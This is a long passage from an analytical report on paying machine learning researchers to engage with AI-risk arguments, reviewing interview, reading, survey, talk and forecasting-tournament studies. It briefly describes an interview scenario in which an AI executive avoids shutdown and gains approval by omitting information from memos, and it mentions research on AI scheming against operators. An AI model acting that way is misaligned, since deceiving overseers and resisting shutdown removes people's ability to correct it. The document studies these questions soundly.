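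### How much money, and for how long?

A modest fee can persuade a researcher to give an hour of their time. Gates offered more for the 11 interviews with public transcripts than for the main study, and doubted that the senior researchers in that group would have agreed without the money. Getting scientists to change topic costs far more, and the best evidence on the price comes from medicine.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money, typically $2–3 million, for research on a narrow topic. He measured how far each topic was from a scientist's earlier publications, using software that scores two documents as similar when they share many rare terms. He then looked at who applied, because scientists' choices between larger sums for distant topics and smaller sums for closer ones show how much money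 would make up for the distance. His model also accounted for how many rivals each applicant could expect.

Getting a scientist to shift research topic by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funding. An earlier version of the study put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation isn't very far. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one would be testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would need the fourfold increase to find the average project as attractive as the close one.

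*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that it costs roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change their work by 30%, a change that is common in the data. Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than money in the decision to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

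Myers also checked whether winning changed what scientists did. He compared winners with applicants whose proposals were just as good but had a lower chance of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more and wrote papers closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four or five years.

Funders can't copy a fee from these results, because NIH grants pay for laboratories rather than adding to a scientist's personal wealth, and a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher can often change topic and keep the same computers, and a month of reading costs far less than $4 million. But the distance between a researcher's current topic and the new one probably matters here too, since both Gates and Hobbhahn noticed its importance in conversation. Offering someone in reinforcement learning an alignment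 problem about reinforcement learning is likely to be cheaper than paying them to start again in another area.

Myers said in 2019 that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Paid engagement is fairly close to such a grant. It may also be good value, since Myers estimates that the extra cost of steering research towards a topic may be more than offset by the more productive scientists who compete for targeted grants.

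In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at 150 large US research institutions about a hypothetical grant whose size and duration varied at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but didn't have this effect on other professors. Realistic changes to the grant, of 15% to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year to spend it. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what recipients do.

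These answers were about hypothetical money, but the point about who applies should hold even more strongly for paid engagement, because a longer programme takes researchers away from their own work, while a longer grant gives them more time for it. A six-month programme will therefore lose busy people and keep those who were already interested. For senior researchers, a few days spread over a year might work better, and would also give them time to develop their objections between meetings.

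### Time or results

A funder who pays for time risks getting nothing for the money. Paying for results moves that risk to the researcher, but then someone has to decide what counts as a result. The Future Fund offered prizes for changing its own estimates, and also promised $50,000 each for the three analyses that most informed its views and $15,000 each for the next three to ten. It named past essays that might have won its prize for the best critique, including one by the economist Robin Hanson. Entrants can learn from such examples what standard to aim for, but also what the judges like.

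For a programme of about a month, a flat fee paid when the researcher delivers a written assessment seems a sensible compromise. The organisers could reject an assessment if it showed no sign that the researcher had done the reading, but not because they disagreed with it. An outsider should decide doubtful cases, because people tend to see arguments against their own views as careless.

### Who picks the reading, and who may publish

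Whoever chooses the reading largely decides which version of the arguments a participant sees. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdocs took papers seriously, even without peer review, but tended to dismiss blog posts. This is awkward because much of the thinking about AI risk first appeared on LessWrong. According to Transformer, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people who have gained significant trust from existing members. A reading list drawn mostly from those sites would give a participant one community's own version of the arguments.

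The reading list should also include criticism from outsiders. A paper described in Transformer compares studies of AI systems scheming against their operators with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, and warns that worried researchers may read too much into what a system does. Participants should be able to choose some of the reading themselves, since they know which objections they find hardest to give up.

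The contract must also specify who may publish what. Otherwise, a funder could publicise the participants it persuaded and withhold the refutations. Some participants may want privacy too, since a researcher who now takes AI risk seriously may not want every colleague to know. One arrangement would let participants choose whether to publish their own essays, while the organisers publish anonymous totals covering all participants.

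A programme that invites company researchers should get their employers' written permission before they begin, since permission will be much harder to get once the researchers have written something that embarrasses the company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers closely for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for discussion of its downsides.

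### Does payment bias the conclusion?

No study appears to have tested whether payment changes what researchers conclude about AI risk, but evidence from medicine and the courts suggests that it might.

*Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared American doctors' prescriptions with records of what drug companies had given them. Most of the gifts were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal had 18% to 118% higher odds of prescribing the promoted drug instead of its rivals, depending on the drug. This may be because companies feed doctors who already like their products. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) addressed much of this problem by following the same doctors over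 time. Prescriptions of the promoted drug rose in the months after a payment, and paid and unpaid doctors had shown no difference in trend beforehand.

Sponsors may affect research as well. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and device studies and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

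An experiment on expert witnesses comes closest to paid engagement. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files. They randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores, and the gap was wider on the scale that left more to their judgement.

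Like participants in a paid reading programme, these experts received money for their time, studied a file and gave an opinion, and the fee did not depend on the answer. Forecasting an AI catastrophe leaves even more to judgement, because it has no standard scoring sheet. But courtroom experts know which answer their side wants, whereas a funder can tell participants that it wants criticism, and may mean it. The evidence on drugs is less relevant, because drug companies design many of the trials they sponsor, and a doctor who prescribes one statin instead of another is making a small private decision, not a public statement about human extinction.

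Some participants may also lean towards scepticism to show that the payment hasn't influenced them. On balance, a funder well known for worrying about AI should expect paid participants to lean somewhat towards worry, though how far is unknown.

The organisers could measure this. Myers and Tham randomly varied the reward for completing their survey, which helped them estimate how the people who answered differed from those who didn't. A paid-engagement programme could likewise offer each invited researcher either $2,000 or $5,000 at random. If the better-paid group ended up more worried, the money would be affecting either who came or what they concluded. To separate these, the organisers could pay half of the $2,000 group a surprise bonus after they had accepted. The bonus couldn't affect who came, so any difference it made would be in what they concluded. With a few dozen participants,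 only a large effect would be detectable.

### Do funders shape what the field believes?

Critics make a similar charge about AI safety as a whole. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field's ideas spread through forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and that donors' money has strengthened the community behind them. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, takes career advice from the same community and goes on to build language models at a technology company. The student realises only later how much that community is shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

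Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI, a large sum for a small field. The figure comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language models, attributed its appeal to "free pizza", students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients.

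Defenders can answer that the beliefs came before the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and many researchers credit his writing, not a grant, with bringing them into the field. Transformer adds that US federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research, so people who wanted to do it had few other sources of funding. This is a good response to the claim that donors bought the field's opinions, but it doesn't rebut the claim that donors decide which opinions can support a career.

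Open Philanthropy has said that it turns down the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that a refusal doesn't indicate which reason applied. That is fair, but an applicant who doesn't know the reason may still rewrite the next proposal to suit what they suppose the funder likes. Open Philanthropy has also backed research that challenges it, recommending $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose forecasting tournament it later rewarded. The grants count in its favour, although they also leave the institute studying questions on which the funder it relies on has opinions.

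Another response, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), accepts much of the criticism but faults Ahmed and colleagues for describing a closed community without proposing minimum standards of research. It would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose how they had tried to find flaws in their own results, so that outsiders could challenge the results. Such rules would improve the research that gets done but would do little to get research done on questions that no funder wants to pay for.

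Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's practices and did not measure whether a grant had changed anyone's mind. Funders could find out by using Myers's method to survey successful applicants and equally good ones rejected for lack of budget, both when they applied and two years later, and see whether the two groups' opinions had diverged. Thomas-Walters's audit of talent programmes found no such comparison, so funders have yet to collect the evidence that would best answer their critics.

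### Safeguards

The contract should promise the full fee whatever the participant concludes. This removes the obvious incentive to agree with the funder, but not the hope of a later grant or job. The funder could bar participants from its other grants for two years, or have any applications judged by people who haven't seen their answers. Participants might still be influenced by gratitude, and the forensic experts tended to favour their supposed employers even though their pay was fixed.

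Texts that criticise the arguments for AI risk help prevent participants from agreeing only because they have heard one side. Critics should choose these texts, because an organiser who is worried about AI will tend to pick objections that already have a well-known reply. A sceptical organiser would have the same problem when choosing arguments for AI risk.

Participants can more easily give answers the funder dislikes if the organiser is independent. A university department or a survey company could run the sessions, collect the answers and pass them on without names. The Future Fund did part of this. Beckstead wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc would select the outside panel. An organiser who needs the same funder's money next year is only partly independent, so the funder should pay the whole cost in advance. It would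 be even better if two funders who disagree about AI split the cost.

Both participants and organisers need the freedom to publish, in case the funder would rather hide the result. The organisers should announce what they will measure before the programme starts. Participants' essays can still mislead readers if the people who write them are unrepresentative. If five enthusiasts out of twenty participants write essays and the others don't, readers will see unanimous support, so the organisers should also publish a count of all twenty verdicts and say how many people dropped out.

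## Short engagement: interviews, readings and talks

The cheapest option for a funder is to ask for about an hour of a researcher's time. Five studies looked at engagement on roughly this scale. Vael Gates was involved in three of them, having run the 97 interviews, helped run a reading study and then founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to mid-career machine learning professionals.

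| Study | Who took part | Time per person | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, 2022 | 97 AI researchers | 40–60 minutes | Yes |
| Reading study, 2022 | About 28 machine learning researchers | About 3.5 hours | Yes |
| Survey with a short reading, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Under 15 minutes | None mentioned |
| Calls, 2023–2025 | 311 machine learning professionals | 37 minutes on average | No |
| Public talk, 2026 | 89 members of the audience | About an hour | No |

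Only the 2025 survey used random assignment, so the other four can't separate the effect of the engagement from the effects of other events in participants' lives.

### An hour with an interviewer

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates drew 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations. The random draw didn't make the interviewees typical, because Gates recalls that fewer than 5% of those invited usually replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable people who had some time or wanted the money. The invitation offered a fixed payment for a fixed amount of time and didn't mention AI safety, which at least kept it from attracting mainly people who already worried about AI.

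The fee was probably modest. *April 2023* (2023), a list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund in the effective altruism movement, includes $9,900 to Gates in February 2022 for a study of how AI researchers perceive safety. That is about $100 for each of the 97 interviews, though Gates may have had other funding.

Much of each conversation concerned an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owner has told it to maximise profit, try not to exploit people and avoid running out of money. Engineers don't yet know how to turn goals like these into something a machine can optimise. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Later in the story, the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If people approve its plans based on a one-page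 memo, it can win approval by leaving things out. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and whether that was dangerous too.

Of the 95 people who responded to the argument about unintended goals, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Many of these researchers were evidently working out their views as they talked. Those who rejected the argument often expected engineers to solve the problem as a normal part of building AI, or to catch it in testing. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and took this as a limit on how bad AI misalignment could get. The usual replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design an AI's objective that way and that people, or other AI systems, would monitor it.

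Of the 82 people who answered Gates's follow-up email, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action at work. The email also asked for permission to publish an anonymous transcript. Gates didn't email 11 of the 97 interviewees because they had already given that permission.

If the interview had no effect on the 15 people who didn't answer, those shares fall to 43% and 12% of all 97, and if it affected all 15, they rise to 59% and 28%. The missing answers therefore don't change the results much, but the people who never accepted the invitation matter far more. At a response rate of 5%, Gates would have needed more than 1,800 invitations to get 92 interviews, so the 12 new actions amount to fewer than seven per thousand people invited.

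The more serious weakness is that the question about beliefs didn't ask what had changed or in which direction. A researcher who came away less convinced of the case for AI risk could truthfully answer yes. Of the 47 people who had accepted the argument about unintended goals and later replied, 45% reported a lasting effect. By subtraction, so did about 60% of the respondents who had not accepted it. The project's statistical report suggests that even unconvinced people found the discussion interesting. That seems right, but it also means that the 51% can't be read as a conversion rate.

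New actions showed the opposite pattern. About 19% of those who accepted the argument about unintended goals reported a new action, compared with about 9% of the others. For the shutdown argument the pattern reversed again, with 11% of those who accepted it and about 19% of those who didn't reporting one. Only 12 people reported a new action, so these differences may well be noise. The question also didn't define a new action, so people might have counted anything from reading one paper on alignment to starting a research project on it.

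Of the people who answered the later email, 11 had expressed interest in alignment work during the interview and 28 had said no to it. None of the 11 reported a new action, while seven of the 28 did. If interest made no difference, chance alone would leave the 11 with no new actions about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't show that interested people are less likely to act. It is still a good reason not to count them as recruits. Almost all the people who expressed interest said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

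It's also unclear how far the results depended on Gates. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how open they are, separately from the quality of the arguments. Gates also thought it helped to come across as friendly, know the subject well and hold a post at Stanford. All of this may have improved the interviews, but it may also have made people more reluctant to tell Gates afterwards that the conversation had made no difference. An organiser who hired ten interviewers to repeat the exercise couldn't assume they would do as well.

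### Three and a half hours of reading

An interviewer can answer objections as they come up, but interviewing a thousand people is much harder than sending them a reading list. In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI risk and rate them. The ratings were part of a longer survey, for which Gates paid the participants afterwards.

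Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which argues that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman for researchers who work on language came next. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard.

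Gates and Burns noted that the pieces by Carlsmith and Cotra and a talk by Paul Christiano, all of which did poorly, are popular among effective altruists. The Future Fund, for instance, had pointed its prize entrants to a report by Carlsmith. Organisers who send out their own favourites may therefore be sending what machine learning researchers like least. In written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears, and wanted writers to be realistic instead of speculative.

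Participants can like a text without being persuaded by it. A reader of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, and that an article on another subject could have won. Carlsmith argues directly for a conclusion that many participants found alarming or far-fetched, so they were unlikely to enjoy it as much. The question about agreement doesn't solve this problem, because people readily agree with a mild claim they already believed. Several readers wanted to know how much each piece had changed participants' minds. Gates acknowledged having no data on what researchers thought after reading different kinds of material.

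One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on with their career as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field and why some people expected a catastrophe. Gates's talk is the best evidence that researchers will tolerate discussion of alignment and existential risk, since it covers them throughout and still did well. It also had the advantage of describing what about a hundred of the participants' colleagues had said. But the participants knew that Gates had given the talk, was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them. Gates doubted that this affected their answers much, because they seemed happy to criticise.

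*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which Gates and Burns reported the results, drew further questions about the study's design. Every participant read the same pieces in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of a piece's quality from the effect of its position. They started with Stuart Russell and Bowman, then Steinhardt, then half an hour each of Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano, and finished with Gates's talk and a short piece by John Schulman on common misconceptions. Carlsmith may have done worse because he came straight after Steinhardt, or Christiano because he followed an hour of pessimistic material.

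Participants also saw the authors' names, which may partly explain complaints that a text is "speculative" or "philosophical". One commenter suggested swapping the names to test this. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but didn't expect to have the money or access to researchers to run such a test.

The exact ranking deserves little weight. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for how much people liked it, and Gates's averaged 5.4. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if participants really liked the two equally. That calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces, so comparing each person's two scores might have detected a smaller difference.

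Some commenters disagreed about whether anyone should choose texts this way. One was extremely worried about selecting arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. Another saw nothing wrong with starting from points that fit a reader's existing views, provided every statement was honest, and thought sceptics should feel free to do the same. Much depends on the funder's aim. Someone recruiting researchers can reasonably begin with Steinhardt, but a critic paid to test the case for existential risk needs to read the best argument for it, even if that is Carlsmith's, which other researchers rated poorly.

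### Five minutes and a control group

Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts and turned the most common into nine statements, such as that AGI is too far away to worry about. Participants rated their agreement with each statement, read a randomly chosen passage and then rated the statements again.

One passage came from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which was also on Gates and Burns's reading list. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. A third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, vividly described the near future. The control was a WIRED article about a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI. It did not discuss AGI or existential risk.

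Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Some readers disliked the texts. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph and added, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that."

Field takes the lack of change in experts' answers as evidence that they hold robust, coherent worldviews, and suggests that they may be defensive. The experiment was too small to show this. About 22 people read each text, and answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. With those numbers, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the readers of two texts only if their average final answers differed by about one point. That is more than half the 1.7-point gap between academics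 and AI safety researchers before the reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after would make the test more sensitive, but few people would expect a five-minute passage to have an effect close to that size.

The participants weren't a random sample of experts either. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 who took part, 24 dropped out before the last part of the survey. If they dropped out because they found their passage silly, the remaining answers would make the passages look more persuasive than they were.

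The survey is more informative about what experts already knew, although its most quotable figure is wrong. According to the abstract, 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true figure could be much higher because the 63% includes people who recognised the name. A funder relying on the abstract would overestimate how many experts had never heard of the concept.

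People who don't know the term may still have thought of the argument. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and some of them must have reached that view without knowing the term.

People who knew AI safety vocabulary were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only about 26 people knew the term, so the 15% is about four people. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a safety fellowship in Cambridge. They were likely to know the term and strongly rejected the statement about turning AI off, so they probably account for some of the difference.

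### A talk at Harvard

A talk reaches more people at once than an interview and requires less of them than three hours of reading. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better.

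About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed anonymous surveys both before and after. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and offered seven ranges as answers. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median can only jump from one range to the next. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one afterwards and six gave a lower one.

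The 29 people who raised their estimates were 33% of the matched group and 16% of all attendees. The 16% is a minimum, since nobody knows how the other attendees' estimates changed. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed or for unrelated reasons.

People who knew the least about the arguments beforehand raised their estimates the most. Those who had heard or read a little raised them by 12 points on average, those with moderate knowledge by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. All these groups started from similar estimates, so higher starting estimates don't explain why the better-informed people moved less.

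The ten self-described experts lowered their average by four points, but only two of them changed their answers. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, including the one about language models. It's equally possible that the experts had heard all of it before and two of them happened to reconsider.

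The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. Someone who found the discussion easy to follow might have rated themselves an expert, while someone surprised by it might have decided they had known only a little. People who were surprised would also be more likely to raise their estimates, so the timing of the question could explain some of the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

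The authors were also the speaker and the moderator. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Readers can check the arithmetic, but both men had a stake in the result. They also surveyed people immediately afterwards and didn't follow up, so the rise may have faded within days.

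Confidence rose along with the estimates. It rose most among people who had known only a little, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people genuinely updating their beliefs. A funder who wants the arguments tested might find it less encouraging, because the people who gained the most confidence had known the least and had spent an hour listening to one advocate.

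### Calls without a fee

Arkose tried to make one-to-one conversations routine. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 machine learning professionals, 96% of whom had only one call. Unlike Gates's interviews, the calls were openly meant to get people into AI safety. Staff introduced the risks, suggested research directions that suited the person's expertise and described jobs, funding and training. They could also refer people to advisers from a list of 41 experts. Afterwards, 114 people set themselves goals and agreed to let Arkose check on their progress.

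Recruitment was slow: Arkose sent 200 to 500 invitations a week, and 2.3% of them got a response, or roughly five to twelve a week. Gates recalled only that the response rate for the paid interviews was usually below 5%, so these figures don't show whether offering a fee brought in more people. Only 179 of the calls came from emails to conference paper authors. The other 132 came by other routes, and probably included some with people who had applied for a call themselves and so already had some interest in the subject.

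Only 52% of participants gave Arkose feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If it had no such effect on the rest, the share falls to 41% of all participants. This is close to the 43% minimum for Gates's interviews, but Gates asked people half a year later whether their beliefs had changed, while Arkose asked people minutes after a helpful conversation to predict what they would do next.

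Most of the predicted acceleration was small. After 161 calls, Arkose published a breakdown of 86 answers. About 62% of respondents expected to move up to three months faster, which could mean a few weeks. Another 14% expected to save three to twelve months, and 3.5% reported a significant change of direction. Those last two groups come to about 15 people, which is 9% of all the calls even if nobody who skipped the question benefited. That would be a respectable result for a 37-minute call if the predictions came true.

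However, bringing a move into AI safety forward by three months only helps if the person eventually makes the move. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications. Arkose replied that it had surveyed people six months after their calls but was cautious about sharing individual successes, to protect their privacy. Outsiders therefore had to judge the programme mainly by what participants said about it.

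Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money, after applying to every major funder interested in this kind of field-building and to several minor ones. The funders gave little explanation, and often none, so their refusals aren't evidence that the calls had failed. Arkose's best guess was that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject, though it expected there were other reasons too. One person who read about the closure doubted that any other organisation filled the same niche.

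### Newcomers and experts

The studies use "expert" in two senses, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Gates's interviewees were nearly all experts in machine learning, but only 41% of them had heard of AI alignment. The ten experts at Harvard claimed to know the arguments about AI risk, but did not necessarily know how to train a neural network.

The results are fairly consistent if expertise in AI is separated from familiarity with the arguments about its risks. Many machine learning researchers said that an hour's conversation had affected them, and most of them were new to alignment. At Harvard, people who had known less about AI risk changed their views more. Gates also saw signs that the interviews had more lasting effects on people new to the subject, but found it hard to tell. None of the three interviewees who already worked on alignment reported a lasting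 effect or a new action. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't seem to prevent someone from responding to a short discussion of its risks, but having heard the arguments before probably does.

This seems to conflict with the survey, in which people familiar with the ideas were more worried. One explanation is that people become more worried when they first meet the arguments and then stay that way. If so, most of the change happens in the first hour, and a funder would gain little by paying for a second. But the same pattern would appear if the arguments persuaded only some newcomers and the others stopped reading, because the people who went on to learn the vocabulary would mostly be those who were worried from the start. An unpaid talk or course can't show which explanation is right, because unpersuaded people are free to leave. A programme that paid everyone to keep reading could, if it had a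 comparison group and someone other than the host asked the questions.

The five studies provide almost no evidence about informed sceptics. The five researchers Gates interviewed on recommendation had thought unusually carefully about alignment, but they were among the 11 who had agreed to publication in advance, so Gates never asked them whether the conversation had any lasting effect. The experts at Harvard weren't sceptics. Field's sample included many doubters, with 43% agreeing that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, but he gave them only five minutes with a passage, and they had no way to get replies to their objections.

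## Paying people who disagree to argue at length

Informed sceptics need time to press their objections and someone to answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid such people to argue at length. Its 2022 tournament included four months of discussion about several threats to humanity, and a smaller project in 2023 spent eight weeks on AI alone. In both cases, the two sides disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

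### A tournament about the end of the world

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who did the minimum for the lowest fee would have earned roughly $40 to $55 an hour, which is good pay for a spare-time activity but low for a machine learning researcher at a large company.

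Participants began by forecasting alone, which gave the organisers a record of what each person thought before anyone could influence them. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. After that, the two groups met in mixed teams, and in the last stage they saw the reasoning of other teams.

Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked soon enough to reward the forecasters, so for questions about the years after 2030, the organisers asked participants to predict what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and rewarded accurate predictions. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that people who are good at predicting their peers are also good at predicting the world. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, some evidence supports that assumption for short-range forecasts, but it may not hold for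 long-range ones. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

Experts on AI remained much more worried about it than superforecasters did, as the median forecasts show.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, tended to be less worried. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction at 0.24%, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters' better scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so the scores may partly reflect how well they knew each other.

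The organisers had expected deliberation to make forecasters update on one another's views, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other.

Different views on when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This assumption reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about nine to six. Just over 20 AI experts answered, so the ratios are rough.

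The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A funder who mainly wants able people to take the subject seriously may have less persuading to do than the forecasts suggest.

### Why didn't the debate change more minds?

One explanation is that the debate wasn't very good. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time for the few points that divided people. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

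McCluskey's main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causality, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the person had other doubts they never got around to describing. A participant on the opposite side had a similar complaint about the quality of the debate, but thought the people worried about AI were the ones with only a surface knowledge of machine learning.

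Other participants blamed the format. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months and no longer had to post on the forum. One participant kept wanting to set up calls, because comment threads were a poor way to explore complicated disagreements. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may not have been typical even of those who signed up.

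Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a July 2023 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes McCluskey at length and largely sympathises with him. Alexander thought that discussing AI for a couple of months among a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough for even a smart newcomer to take in the arguments. But he also reports that the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that they mostly kept their views. The tournament led Alexander to lower his own estimate of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

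Karger and colleagues suggest that the lack of movement may be because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than updating by Bayes' rule. Participants may have done this more freely on questions about the distant future, where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

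The pattern in the forecasts also has an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The forecasters' mistake about other people's views is harder to explain without bias, and it suggests that they had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. McCluskey admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he mostly forgot some smart people thought recent progress in AI was hype.

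### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer these criticisms. The project ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

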